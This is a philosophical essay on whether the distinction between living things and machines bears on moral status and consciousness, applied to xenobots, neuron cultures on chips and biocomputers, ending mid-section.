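Bioethicists argued about engineered life before xenobots existed. Cho and colleagues worried that people might stop regarding living things as special if a laboratory could make them. The debate grew in 2010, when Craig Venter's laboratory announced the first bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome. Some called it the creation of artificial life. Nicholson points out that the researchers had copied a natural genome and put it into an existing cell whose own genome they had removed, which is far from building a living cell.

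Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, doubt that creating artificial life is morally significant in itself. They argue that doing so would not support any form of biological reductionism, which is roughly the view that a living thing is only its physical and chemical parts. They also argue that an organism's origin makes no difference to its moral status. For example, a mouse assembled in a laboratory and identical to an ordinary mouse would feel just as much pain if injured.

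This answers Cho and colleagues if they are worried about what engineered life would prove, but it is a weaker answer if they are worried about how people would react, since people can draw conclusions that do not follow. The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala, agreed that the arguments against artificial life fail, but granted that making it can sometimes encourage a problematic kind of reductionism. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether it does, because that is a question about public attitudes.

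Douglas and colleagues also distinguish creating life from deriving organisms from existing life. By that standard nobody has created a xenobot or a neuron culture, because the cells come from existing frogs or people. This supports an objection in *Synthetic Biology and the Moral Significance of Artificial Life* (2016), a reply to their paper, that their definition of artificial life is too narrow to cover all the main projects of synthetic biology. But Douglas and colleagues' point about origin applies equally to derived organisms. Savulescu has since addressed such cases in a paper on biocomputers with Kagan and colleagues. The University of Oxford's *Synthetic Biology* page, which lists both papers, includes the question of whether people could use a computer made of synthetic human nerve cells merely as an instrument, or would owe it some kind of respect.

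A different objection is that the word "machine" misleads people even when scientists mean it only as a comparison. Boldt argues in *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology* that the word suggests something built from reliable parts that will do what its designer intended. Organisms often don't behave as intended, because they mutate and interact with their surroundings. For instance, some engineers have proposed giving microbes toxin genes that would switch on and kill them if they escaped, but these "suicide genes" tend to mutate over time and work less well.

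Boldt also thinks the metaphor makes it hard to justify treating animals as moral patients. If internal parts reliably cause everything an animal does, there seems to be no room for a subject to whom things matter. This argument is weaker than his warning about safety, because a full account of the nerve signals that make a dog yelp would not show that the dog feels no pain. The danger he describes comes from assuming that an explanation in terms of parts is the only correct one, and Bongard and Levin reject that assumption too. They say they want to raise people's idea of machines, and they describe living things as caring about what happens to them.

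Still, names can influence how people treat a thing before anyone has examined it. *Biological Robots* notes that the formal term for xenobots is "reconfigurable organisms". Calling them organisms rather than robots makes them sound like things with interests of their own instead of things their owner may take apart, but neither name is evidence about the cells.

### Applying the four tests

Origin has weakened most as a test for telling living things from machines. A xenobot's cells are products of evolution, but a computer and a surgeon determined their arrangement. The muscle-driven ray and the neuron culture also mix evolution and design. Nicholson disagrees with Bongard and Levin about much else, but all three agree that a thing's origin does not decide what kind of thing it is.

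Growth and reproduction were always a poor test of whether an individual is alive, since mules are alive but almost always sterile. The neurons on a chip are also alive, although they do not divide. Xenobots do make copies of themselves, but only if someone supplies living cells. Some machines also come close to copying themselves, such as those Bongard and Levin mention that print and assemble almost all of their own parts. These machines still differ greatly from a bacterium, which makes its own parts from nutrients and can divide repeatedly while continuing to function.

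Self-maintenance has held up much better. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional computers, still lists self-repair and regeneration among the abilities that living materials can offer and silicon lacks. But cells that maintain themselves do not necessarily make the whole device self-maintaining. The ray's rat cells maintain themselves, but its rubber and gold do not. A xenobot repairs its whole body and needs little more than fresh water, although it does not feed, so it must be living on its reserves. According to *Biological Robots*, robots made from mammal cells would need a special fluid and carefully controlled carbon dioxide. This should apply to anthrobots too.

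The neuron culture does less for itself than a xenobot. The CL1's box feeds the neurons and removes their waste, as the rest of a body would. A fish also depends on its surroundings, since it dies outside water, but it finds its own food and gets rid of its own waste. In Nicholson's terms, the culture resembles a part of an organism that has lost the whole. It is certainly alive, but it is doubtful whether it is an organism. The complete CL1 is not one, because the cells do not build or repair the chip and the pumps.

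The same test helps with a puzzle from Rafael Mestre of the University of Southampton and his colleagues, reported in Big Think. They imagine robots that acquire more kinds of tissue every year, until people wonder whether the robots can feel pain. Big Think asks when such a robot would be more of a living being than a machine. On Nicholson's account, that depends on how far the robot keeps itself going. The share of tissue is a bad guide to this, because a robot could be nine-tenths muscle and still depend on a technician for every repair. Self-maintenance comes in degrees, so some robots could be hard to classify even for someone who knew exactly how they worked.

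The test of purposes also still works, as long as a thing's own purposes are distinguished from those people give it. People gave the neurons the task of playing Pong, but playing well did not help them survive, because their nutrients did not depend on the score. Similarly, a xenobot is fast because its designers selected for speed. But an ox that pulls a plough for a farmer also has ends of its own. Nicholson says that the users of domesticated animals "hijack" their activity, and something similar happens in a neuron culture, whose cells work to stay alive whatever task they are given. Such purposes require no wish or feeling, since a bacterium has them too. They would make the culture a moral patient only if being alive is enough for moral status.

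## What gives a thing moral status

Hardly anyone thinks that being alive is enough to give a thing moral status. A gardener pulls up weeds, a cook boils jars to kill bacteria, and a technician throws out a dish of skin cells after an experiment. Most people would say that none of them has wronged the living things they killed. People have mostly believed that no machine is a moral patient, so learning that a thing was a machine was a good reason to stop worrying about its feelings. But the moral boundary has never followed the line between living things and machines, because many living things were left outside it too.

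Even the narrower belief may not hold forever. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, notes that the nonhuman beings people tend to count as moral patients are all alive, but suggests that this may only be because no strong nonliving candidate has appeared yet. Whether he is right depends on what grounds moral status.

### Being alive

Biocentrism is the view that every living thing is a moral patient. The best argument for it builds on Nicholson's point that an organism's activity serves the organism itself. If so, a drought is bad for a tree and not just for its owner, and people can act for the tree's sake.

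DeGrazia replies that a need is not an interest. A painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, and the moon needs not to be destroyed if it is to go on existing, but neither has anything at stake. These examples don't quite answer the argument, because a tree, unlike a painting, works to keep itself going. His better point is that a tree cannot care whether it survives. McKeown makes a similar point in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, using a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Puryear. Harvesting may matter *for* a wheat plant, because it stops the plant from doing what wheat plants do, but it does not matter *to* the plant, which has no experiences.

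A biocentrist could question whether plants have no experiences. *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2025) examines the proposal that all living things are sentient, starting from a theory that living itself involves responding to what is good or bad for oneself. The paper finds the case for the proposal plausible but incomplete, because a bacterium could respond differently to food and poison without either one feeling good or bad to it. The case for limiting sentience to animals is also inconclusive. If all life were sentient, biocentrists would be right about which things matter, but those things could still matter because they feel rather than because they are alive.

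Biocentrism also gives odd answers about biocomputers. If every living cell counts, a chip with 200,000 neurons holds 200,000 moral patients, and a small skin graft holds even more. If only whole organisms count, the chip may hold none, since it is doubtful that a cell culture is an organism. Neither answer depends on how the neurons are connected or what they do together, although these are the reasons people worry about biocomputers.

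### Sentience

Peter Godfrey-Smith's lecture *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023) describes as common the view that all and only sentient systems deserve moral concern. DeGrazia defends this view. He argues that a thing has moral status if and only if it has interests, people have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. A cat meets these conditions, since tormenting a cat for fun is wrong because of what it does to the cat. Other sentient beings also have an interest in not being tormented, and DeGrazia thinks ignoring their interests would be a kind of bigotry. He concludes that sentience is sufficient for moral status. He thinks it is also necessary, because a thing that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant cannot care what happens to it and so has no interests.

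The case that sentience is sufficient for moral status is strong. Anyone who accepts that a dog's pain matters would have to explain why the same pain would not matter in a robot, if a robot could feel it, and the fact that the robot isn't alive does not explain why.

The claim that moral status requires feelings is easier to attack, because the argument for it assumes that interests require feelings. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, calls this the default view of which things have a good of their own, and contrasts it with a rival view based on teleology, the purposes in a thing's activity. DeGrazia acknowledges a possible exception, a being that is conscious and has values but never feels anything good or bad. It might seem wrong to frustrate such a being for no reason, even though it would not suffer.

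### Having goals

That possible exception suggests a different basis for moral status, agency, which is roughly the capacity to act on goals. The best argument for it is that overriding a competent adult's decision about her own life seems wrong even if she never finds out and never feels worse. Agency might also be easier to detect than feeling. Kirgis, in *Is consciousness prerequisite for moral patienthood?*, argues against basing moral status on consciousness, partly so that judgments about moral status depend less on the hard problem, the question of why physical processes come with experience.

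Detecting agency is difficult too, because behaviour can mislead. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, therefore look at what a system does to an input I on the way to producing a response R. They distinguish three classes:

- **Class I:** R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t). The response is the input multiplied by a factor α, plus random noise ε. The factor may drift, but never because of the input. A simple reflex is an example.
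- **Class II:** R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The rule T transforms the input in a way that cannot be reversed, and the result can depend on earlier inputs, but the rule stays the same.
- **Class III:** Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). Each response can change the rule that will transform the next input. G describes how.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only a Class III system could be an agent. To find a system's class, a researcher can feed it a signal that rises and falls regularly, and plot the output against the input. They did this in simulations of three devices. A thermostat produced fixed points on the plot because it had no memory. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, repeatedly traced the same loop. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that drifted from one cycle to the next, which is the sign of Class III.

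A neuron culture that learns would belong in Class III. In the grid experiment's formula, b corresponds to T and changes as the network adapts. But adjustable memristors and some artificial neural networks are also in Class III. An organoid whose responses fade with use, like those of Nadimi and colleagues, might also qualify, although it may just be wearing out. The test can rule out agency in a simple device but cannot establish it in a more complicated one. Kagan and colleagues accept this, and call Class III processing necessary but not sufficient for agency.

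They also hold that even a high level of agency would not give a system moral status unless the agency was conscious. Their lead author works for Cortical Labs, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but there is a good independent argument for it. *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* (Torrance, 2005) imagines a ski resort where a computer decides each day whether a run is safe to open. People might hold the computer accountable for a bad decision, yet it has no more interests of its own than the cable car. Someone who switches off a chess program mid-game stops it from reaching a goal, but the program loses nothing it cares about. Overriding the woman's decision is different because she is conscious and the decision matters to her. Agency without consciousness therefore seems insufficient for moral status. Agency with consciousness but no pleasant or unpleasant feelings is a harder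 case, because there the two grounds conflict.

### Being human, or made of human cells

Many people think that every human being matters equally, including newborns and people in a coma, who cannot reason as well as some animals can. The best argument for treating being human as a ground of moral status is that it explains this equality. McKeown quotes the philosopher Matthew Liao, who holds that such people have rights because they belong to a kind of being that typically has the relevant abilities. The main objection is that the tormented cat matters without being human. Being human could still be enough for moral status, as one ground among several.

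None of this implies that human cells matter. A dish of human skin cells is human in origin, but it is not a human being. Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum (2025) explain in *Organoid Ethical Typology* that laboratories have grown cell cultures for decades under ethical rules, and that the familiar issues with human material include donors' consent and the sale of cell lines. These issues mainly concern what people owe the donors. Gaillard and colleagues think neural organoids could raise a further question because feelings depend on the nervous system, so a complex enough organoid might acquire a moral status of its own.

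Suppose that a mouse culture and a human culture like those in the Pong experiment differed only in species, and had the same connections, activity and feelings, if any. On the human-cell view, only the human culture would be a moral patient, and it is hard to see why. If human neurons are more likely to form a network that can feel, as a defender might say, then human origin is evidence of sentience rather than a ground of moral status.

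*When to create embryos or organoids for research* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025) describes the practice of putting human neural cells into animals' brains to study how the tissue develops in a living body. If human cells were a ground of moral status, transplanting a human neural organoid into a rat's brain would by itself give the rat, or part of it, a new moral claim on people. But laboratories also grow human stem cells as tumours in mice, and it would be strange to say that a tumour makes a mouse matter more.

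The organoid seems different from a tumour because it might change what the rat can feel or understand. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that animals with human neural tissue raise questions of moral status particularly when the human cells might affect their cognitive abilities. If the transplant left the rat's mental life unchanged, the rat would matter as much as before, which is already a good deal if it can suffer. If the transplant gave the rat new abilities, those abilities would explain any change in its status, whether the graft came from a human or another rat. The rat also provides the blood supply and body that an organoid in a dish lacks. The human neurons might therefore contribute to the rat's experience without having any of their own.

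### The potential to become a person

Some people hold that an embryo already has moral status because, if nothing interrupts its development, it will become a conscious person. This view can explain why it might be wrong to destroy something that cannot feel anything yet. The usual objection is that the potential to become something does not bring the rights that come with being it. For example, a medical student is a potential surgeon but does not yet have a surgeon's right to operate.

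Even if the potential to become a person is a ground for moral status, it gives a biocomputer little claim to that status. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that brain organoids have far less of this potential than an embryo. The neurons in a CL1 have even less, because they are already specialised cells that no longer divide, and playing Pong better would not bring them any closer to becoming a person.

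Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people who base moral status on potential, or on membership of the human species, may have to reject research on even the earliest embryos and should favour carefully limited organoids instead. People who base it only on present abilities could reach the opposite conclusion. On the evidence the paper reviews, consciousness is unlikely before the 24th week of pregnancy, so they might worry less about neural tissue from a very early embryo than about a highly developed organoid.

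### Relations to people

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the search for an internal property that gives a thing moral status. *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (Torrance, 2014) illustrates their approach with a gardening robot that acts distressed whenever its owner scolds it. On their social-relational view, whether the robot is in pain and whether it is wrong to scold it are questions with no correct answer apart from the attitudes and practices that a society develops towards such robots.

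The best argument for this view is that nobody can directly observe another being's experiences. People don't check whether a baby or a dog is conscious before they treat it as someone who matters. They live with it and respond to it, and Gunkel doubts that philosophers can prove afterwards that it is conscious.

Torrance's main objection is that a society can be wrong about who can suffer. Oppressors have often denied that their victims could suffer as they themselves could, but this did not make the suffering any less real. A society could also make the reverse mistake and spend scarce resources on the imaginary needs of robots that feel nothing. Torrance accepts that it may be hard to tell what a robot feels. It is also hard to tell whether a distant planet has life, but nobody concludes that public opinion decides the answer.

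Relationships can create special duties, such as a parent's duties to a child, but it is harder to see how they could determine whether a thing matters at all. People might grow fond of a neuron culture that plays Doom and ignore an identical one in a drug company's incubator, even though if one can suffer, the other can too.

### Torrance's organic view

One theory comes closer than any of these to making the line between living things and machines the moral boundary. Torrance first set it out in 2005 and later named it the organic view. It combines four claims:

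1. There is a crucial difference between organisms and mere machines.
2. Only a genuine organism, natural or synthetic, can be a candidate for moral status.
3. Only a being that can feel or have experiences can be a moral patient.
4. Only biological organisms can feel or have experiences.

The main support comes from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-creation. Like Nicholson's account, it describes organisms as systems that keep themselves in existence. Some supporters think this activity gives an organism purposes and also a point of view of its own, which a mere machine lacks. Torrance (2008), in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, asks researchers to take the organic view seriously but warns that it "may not be correct".

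Even on this view, the two lines do not coincide. A plant is an organism, but unless it can feel, the third claim excludes it. The view also does not exclude everything people build. Torrance says that if engineers made a truly self-maintaining system, it would no longer clearly be a machine, and the view would not apply to it. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* notes that people who deny robots moral status because they lack biological structure may judge organic artificial agents differently.

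The neuron culture fits the organic view badly. It is biological, so it is not a mere machine, but it may not be a genuine organism either. The second claim, read strictly, would exclude the culture whatever happened inside it. Yet if a culture turned out to feel pain, the fourth claim would be false, and there would be no good reason left to insist on a whole organism. Moral status in this theory depends on feeling, and biology matters because Torrance links it to feeling.

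An essay on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog defends a related view, that hardware running a computer program cannot gain moral status through its behaviour. Moral status depends instead, on this view, on whether a system duplicates the causes of consciousness in an animal's brain. This rules out the spreadsheet but leaves the culture's status open, because its cells are not running a program.

The philosopher Fabio Tollon makes two objections to the organic view. The first is that it gives no clear test of sentience, so people fall back on intuitions that favour creatures resembling themselves. Fish, for example, can use tools and cooperate, but people rarely give them the concern they give mammals, partly because fish make no sounds people can hear and have no recognisable facial expressions. The second is that nobody can check whether a being truly feels or only appears to. He therefore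 suggests treating apparently sentient beings as moral patients, based on their behaviour, their social relations and evidence about what they are like inside.

Both objections are about how to recognise a moral patient. Sentience may still be what gives a thing moral status, and people may be bad at detecting it, which the example of fish rather supports. Tollon's remedy also helps less with a neuron culture than with a robot, because a culture has no face or voice and its "behaviour" is whatever the software translates its spikes into.

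He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Surgeons are about to reattach a man's severed arm. The arm contains living nerves, but it seems silly to ask whether it is in pain, because there is no mind there to feel it. A neuron culture might be like the arm or more like a very small brain, and the fact that it is alive doesn't settle which.

In a 2014 paper, Torrance lists eleven kinds of evidence that could help investigate such cases, including a nervous system organised as theories of consciousness require, self-maintenance, a childhood-like period of development, signs of needs and aversions, and the ability to report on one's own experiences. He expects the hardest cases to be machines that converse and behave much as people do but are built very differently inside. The neuron culture is hard for the opposite reason, because it has familiar cells but almost no familiar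 behaviour. Missing some of these kinds of evidence cannot be decisive, since a newborn cannot report on its experiences either.

### How the theories judge five cases

Each column of the table asks about one of the proposed grounds.

| | Sentient? | An agent? | Alive? | Made of human cells? | Could become a person? | Do people treat it as a moral patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | No | No | No | No | No | No |
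| Neuron culture on a chip | Disputed | Minimally, at most | Yes | Yes | No | Not as a rule |
| Xenobot | Very unlikely | Doubtful | Yes | No | No | Not as a rule |
| Bee | Plausibly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Newborn | Yes | In simple ways | Yes | Yes | Yes, if not one already | Yes |

The program and the newborn are easy cases because every theory implies the same answer about each, so they don't help us choose between theories. For example, a theory that gave moral status only to human beings would be right about both but wrong about the cat.

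Several possible grounds for moral status often occur together in a person, but a bee lacks some of them. It acts on goals and may well have feelings, but it isn't human and won't become a person. Someone who thinks a bee matters for its own sake is therefore probably relying on sentience, agency or life.

The xenobot clearly meets only one of the proposed grounds for moral status, being alive. Biocentrists may therefore count it as a moral patient, but defenders of the other grounds have little reason to, unless people start treating xenobots as beings that matter. An anthrobot would also meet a second ground because its cells are human, though it is hard to believe that this could make it something people can wrong.

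The neuron culture divides the theories more than anything else in the table. It is clearly alive and made of human cells, but these are among the least convincing grounds for moral status. It clearly lacks the potential to become a person, and its agency is minimal at most. Whether it is sentient, which is the best-supported ground, is disputed. People can therefore disagree about the culture because they accept different grounds, or because they accept the same ground but disagree about the facts. Two people who both care only about sentience could still disagree about a CL1, though they would probably agree about a xenobot.

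If the culture can feel, supporters of most of these theories could agree that it matters morally, because few people deny that suffering is enough for moral status, even if they think other things are enough too. Finding that it cannot feel would settle less of the dispute, because biocentrists and people who value human cells for their own sake could still object to how laboratories use it.

DeGrazia gives one reason to take the possibility seriously. He sets aside "bio-bots", robots containing neural tissue, because he thinks they could presumably become conscious once engineers had solved the technical problems, since neural tissue is known to support consciousness. But the clear examples all come from brains in living bodies, and a culture on a chip is neural tissue without a whole brain or a body.

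## Whether the material matters to consciousness

Neural tissue supports consciousness in people and very probably in many animals, but it is unclear why. The reason could be how the cells are connected and respond to one another, in which case another material with the same organisation would also support consciousness. Or it could be something that only living cells do.

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether the material matters to consciousness, mostly with ordinary computers in mind. An ordinary computer is made of silicon and runs programs, so people who doubted that it could be conscious did not have to say which of these was the obstacle. With a biocomputer they do have to say, because using living neurons removes the obstacle if it is silicon, but not if it is that a computer only runs programs.

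### Replacing a brain with chips

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains that this organisation includes the causes and effects inside a system as well as its outward behaviour. On a simple functionalist account, pain is any state that results from injury and causes distress and attempts to escape. Computational functionalists add that the relevant organisation is a computation. If they are correct, any machine running the right program would be conscious.

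The best-known argument for functionalism about consciousness comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers defends the principle that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, has exactly the same kind of experiences. He assumes the opposite and tries to show that it leads to something unbelievable:

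1. Suppose that a silicon copy of Ann's brain, organised just as hers is, would have no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn her brain into the copy one neuron at a time, using chips that each respond to every signal exactly as the old neuron did.
3. Each swap preserves the organisation, so Ann goes on behaving and judging as before. She still says that the tomato in front of her looks bright red.
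4. She has experiences at the start and none at the end, so they must either vanish at one particular swap or fade along the way.
5. It is hard to believe that they vanish at one swap, because one neuron in 86 billion seems too little to make the difference.
6. It is also hard to believe that they fade. At some stage Ann would have only a dim experience of red while sincerely reporting a vivid one, although she is attentive and reasons perfectly well.
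7. So the supposition is false, and the copy would be conscious.

A second argument addresses the possibility that the copy is conscious but has different experiences, seeing blue where Ann sees red. If a switch passed control back and forth between her brain and the copy, the tomato would change between red and blue for her with each flick. She would never notice, because both systems make the same judgments.

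The philosopher Ned Block replies that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If the material matters, Ann's experiences would change as the chips went in, and people do not always notice when their experience changes. According to Christian de Weerd's survey of the debate for the research group Rethink Priorities, Mogensen argues in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that consciousness might depend on properties of the brain as a whole, and that the point where it ends might be vague. Replacing any single neuron would then not end consciousness, just as losing any single hair does not make a man bald.

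Step 2 is the weakest, because a chip may be unable to do everything a neuron does. Seth gives an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao: neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so replacement chips would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so a neuron's signalling is partly how it maintains itself. If the chips left out these functions, the copy would work differently from Ann's brain, and it would not be absurd for its experiences to differ too.

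A functionalist can answer that the chips could be made as detailed as necessary. But the more of a cell's chemistry they have to reproduce, the less the argument implies about ordinary computers. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires. So the argument could be sound even if no silicon machine could ever be conscious.

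Another challenge concerns what it takes for a computation to happen at all. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a neural network's response to a visual input, recorded what each neuron did, and played the recording back into the same neurons. During playback the neurons would have fired the same way whatever the input, so the network was no longer computing a response in the full sense. In one special case, though, the neurons would also have fired the same way without the playback. Functionalists who tie consciousness to the computation have to say that even this playback would weaken or end consciousness. They could tie consciousness to the neurons' actual activity instead, but then they would have to give up the claim that the program is what matters.

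Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that computational functionalism itself implies that no program is conscious. "Mortal computation" is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term for a computation that cannot be separated from the hardware performing it. A neuron culture's computation is mortal because nobody can copy what the culture has learned, whereas ordinary software can run on another machine after the first one breaks. On Kleiner's argument, a culture is therefore a better candidate for consciousness than a data centre. But mortality can't be enough for consciousness. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used evolutionary algorithms to configure electronic chips, and some of the results worked only at certain room temperatures. Their computation was tied to particular hardware in particular conditions, but that is no reason to think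 that the chips felt anything.

### Replacing chips with neurons

The series can also be run backwards, starting with the silicon copy of Ann's brain and swapping each chip for a living neuron that does exactly what the chip did. If the copy had no experiences, they would have to appear at one swap or grow brighter over many, while Ann's reports stayed the same throughout. Functionalists will find this as hard to believe as before, and Block can give the same reply. With this starting point, the reversal adds nothing, because the steps are the same in reverse order.

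A replacement thought experiment adds more if it begins with an ordinary computer running a chess program. Suppose engineers replace its transistors, the tiny switches inside a chip, one by one with living human neurons that respond to their inputs just as the transistors did. The finished machine consists of human brain cells and still only plays chess. If living neurons were all that consciousness required, experience would have to appear somewhere in this series while the program ran exactly as before. Biological naturalists who doubt that it would appear cannot base their view on the presence of living cells, and have to name something that neurons do in a brain but would not do in this machine.

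The reversed series is awkward for functionalists too. A transistor switches on and off, but a neuron also burns glucose, repairs itself and releases chemicals that affect its neighbours. These differences are irrelevant to consciousness if the only organisation that matters is the chess program. But if the cells' other activities are part of that organisation, the swap changes the organisation as well as the material, and functionalism no longer implies that the two machines are alike in consciousness.

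### What living tissue might add

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on features of living systems that ordinary computers lack. Its defenders disagree about which features matter. De Weerd notes that most defenders are functionalists of a kind, since they think consciousness depends on what a system does, but the activities they count include some too fine-grained to appear in a program.

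Seth's version starts from a theory of perception. The brain receives only signals from the senses, so it has to guess what caused them and correct its guesses when new signals do not fit. Seth takes the contents of experience to be these guesses. The brain also makes predictions about the body, and uses them mainly to control it. For example, blood pressure has to rise briefly when someone stands up, or the person may faint. Seth links moods and emotions, which feel good or bad, to this kind of control. The control serves to keep the body alive, and the same work goes on at every level, down to single neurons, which rebuild their own parts. He therefore sees no point where the living material stops and the information processing begins.

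Seth distinguishes a weaker conclusion from a stronger one. The weaker is that people can understand human consciousness only by seeing humans as living things. The stronger is that consciousness depends on living material, so a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds. Seth finds the weaker conclusion easier to defend and says that his whole case may be wrong. The weaker conclusion does not establish the stronger, because the need to stay alive could explain why people have the feelings they do without being necessary for every possible feeling.

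The cells in a CL1 culture maintain themselves, which is the lowest level of what Seth describes. They don't reach the highest level, because they have no body to regulate and the signals they receive don't affect whether they survive. Seth treats organoids, which usually lack a body and an environment, as an interesting test of whether consciousness could be biological without needing either.

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, distinguishes two kinds of electrical activity in the brain. Neurons fire and make other neurons more or less likely to fire, and a computer can reproduce this network of influences fairly well. The brain also has slower, more diffuse rhythms that span large parts of it, as charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes. The rhythms and the firing affect each other. Godfrey-Smith thinks the rhythms are probably part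 of what makes a brain conscious, perhaps because they unify the activity of separate regions.

His evidence is suggestive. The rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in flies, bees and octopuses as well as in people. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could tell from a fly's brain rhythms which object it was attending to. When they used a reward circuit to make it attend to a duller object, the rhythms changed too. But the rhythms could be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer, which rises when the machine works harder but plays no part in the computing. Changing the rhythms directly is a better test. When researchers used an electrical device on people's scalps to bring a slow brain rhythm into closer synchrony, the people did better at memory tasks. That is evidence that the rhythms do something, although the tasks measured memory, not consciousness.

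A computer can calculate what such rhythms would look like, but Godfrey-Smith argues that this does not give the machine rhythms of its own. A neuron culture has the physical components for such rhythms, because its cells have membranes that charged particles flow across. Recordings can show whether the culture's activity forms large-scale rhythms. Finding them would not be enough to establish consciousness, since Godfrey-Smith reports simple ones in jellyfish-like animals that he considers probably not conscious.

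Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru offer a third version, which they call biological computationalism. They agree with functionalists that the brain computes but deny that it does so in the way a digital computer does. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) gives their account of three differences:

- **It is hybrid.** Sudden events such as spikes occur within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and each affects the other.
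- **Its scales are inseparable.** In a laptop, one can change the chip and keep the program. In a brain, a change in the cells' machinery changes the computation too.
- **Energy shapes it.** The brain has a tight energy budget, which affects how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

Of the three theories, this one fits a neuron culture best. The cells use energy to combine spikes with continuous chemistry. The network's activity also depends on the condition of its cells, though a culture has no brain regions to add the larger scales. But a beating heart also combines sudden electrical events with continuous flows of charged particles, across many scales and with a limited energy supply, so these features can't be sufficient for consciousness. Milinkovic and Aru claim only that consciousness may require this kind of computation, and they allow that other materials could perform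 it.

They still need a reason to think that consciousness requires it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they have not shown why these features should be part of what consciousness is, rather than part of how animals happen to produce it. Their best answer is that tightly connected scales would help explain why a person's experience is unified. Someone at a concert, for example, sees the violinist and hears the violin as parts of one scene. De Weerd replies that some conscious beings might have experiences that are not unified, and that this would matter little morally, because pain would still be pain even if it were not joined to other experiences.

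The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a method that might narrow the list of candidates. If a biological feature is necessary for consciousness, every animal that shows independent signs of consciousness, such as certain complex forms of learning, should have it. De Weerd observes that this method works for features that vary between animals, such as being warm-blooded, but not for metabolism, which every animal has. It could therefore be a stronger test of a theory about particular brain rhythms than of Seth's theory about life.

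### Schwitzgebel's two kinds of biological naturalism

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides these theories into two kinds by what they imply about a computer's abilities. Theories of the first kind imply that a computer will never be able to do something a conscious animal can, such as behave as flexibly as a frog, because the ability depends on biology. Theories of the second kind imply that a computer might match the frog in behaviour and in the broad workings of its mind, and still have no experiences because it is made of the wrong material.

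His objection to the first kind is that its defenders must show both that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that computers can't achieve it. The leading scientific proposals for such an ability include sharing information widely within a system and monitoring one's own mental states, and a computer could in principle do both. Computers still have trouble controlling a body in a complicated world, but they are improving.

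The best reply may be that what is possible in principle could be hopeless in practice. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, regards it as an open question how brain-like hardware must be to match the brain's mix of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. If these traits depend heavily on living cells, brain-like hardware will have to merge with synthetic biology. This is a serious point about engineering, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on the material. A robot frog that used a thousand times as much power as a real one would be impractical, but its power use would not show that it felt nothing.

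Schwitzgebel makes two objections to the second kind. One is that intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe out of different materials, and it would be odd if only creatures built like us were conscious. Anyone who accepts that such aliens are conscious then has to explain why their material can support consciousness and silicon chips cannot. The other objection is that consciousness ought to make a difference to how a mind works. If two systems learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, and only one is conscious, it is hard to see what consciousness contributes.

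The first objection has a good answer. Aliens that evolved would presumably be alive, so they would maintain themselves and would have had to regulate their bodies to survive. Seth can therefore count them as candidates for consciousness whatever their chemistry, and still exclude a laptop. The objection applies only to people who insist on carbon or human-like cells.

The second objection is harder to answer. Godfrey-Smith claims that a brain and a computer do different things inside, even when the results look similar. He denies that two systems could differ in consciousness if they did exactly the same things inside as well as outside. Two students can write down the same answer to a sum, one by working it out and the other by remembering it, and working it out still contributed to the first student's answer. Consciousness could likewise affect what a frog does even if a machine got the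 same results another way. This makes the second kind of biological naturalism coherent but does not show that it is true, because a difference inside a machine need not matter for experience.

Schwitzgebel's examples are all machines that behave like animals but are made of the wrong material. A neuron culture is made of the right material but can do far less than a frog, so the first kind of biological naturalism gives no reason to think it conscious. Its living cells matter only under the second kind, and even then they may be just part of what consciousness requires.

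### One program on three materials

Suppose an engineer wants to run the same program, P, on three machines. P could be anything from a chess program to one that some theorist believes would be conscious. The engineer builds it from logic gates, which are small units that turn one or two binary inputs into a binary output. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1.

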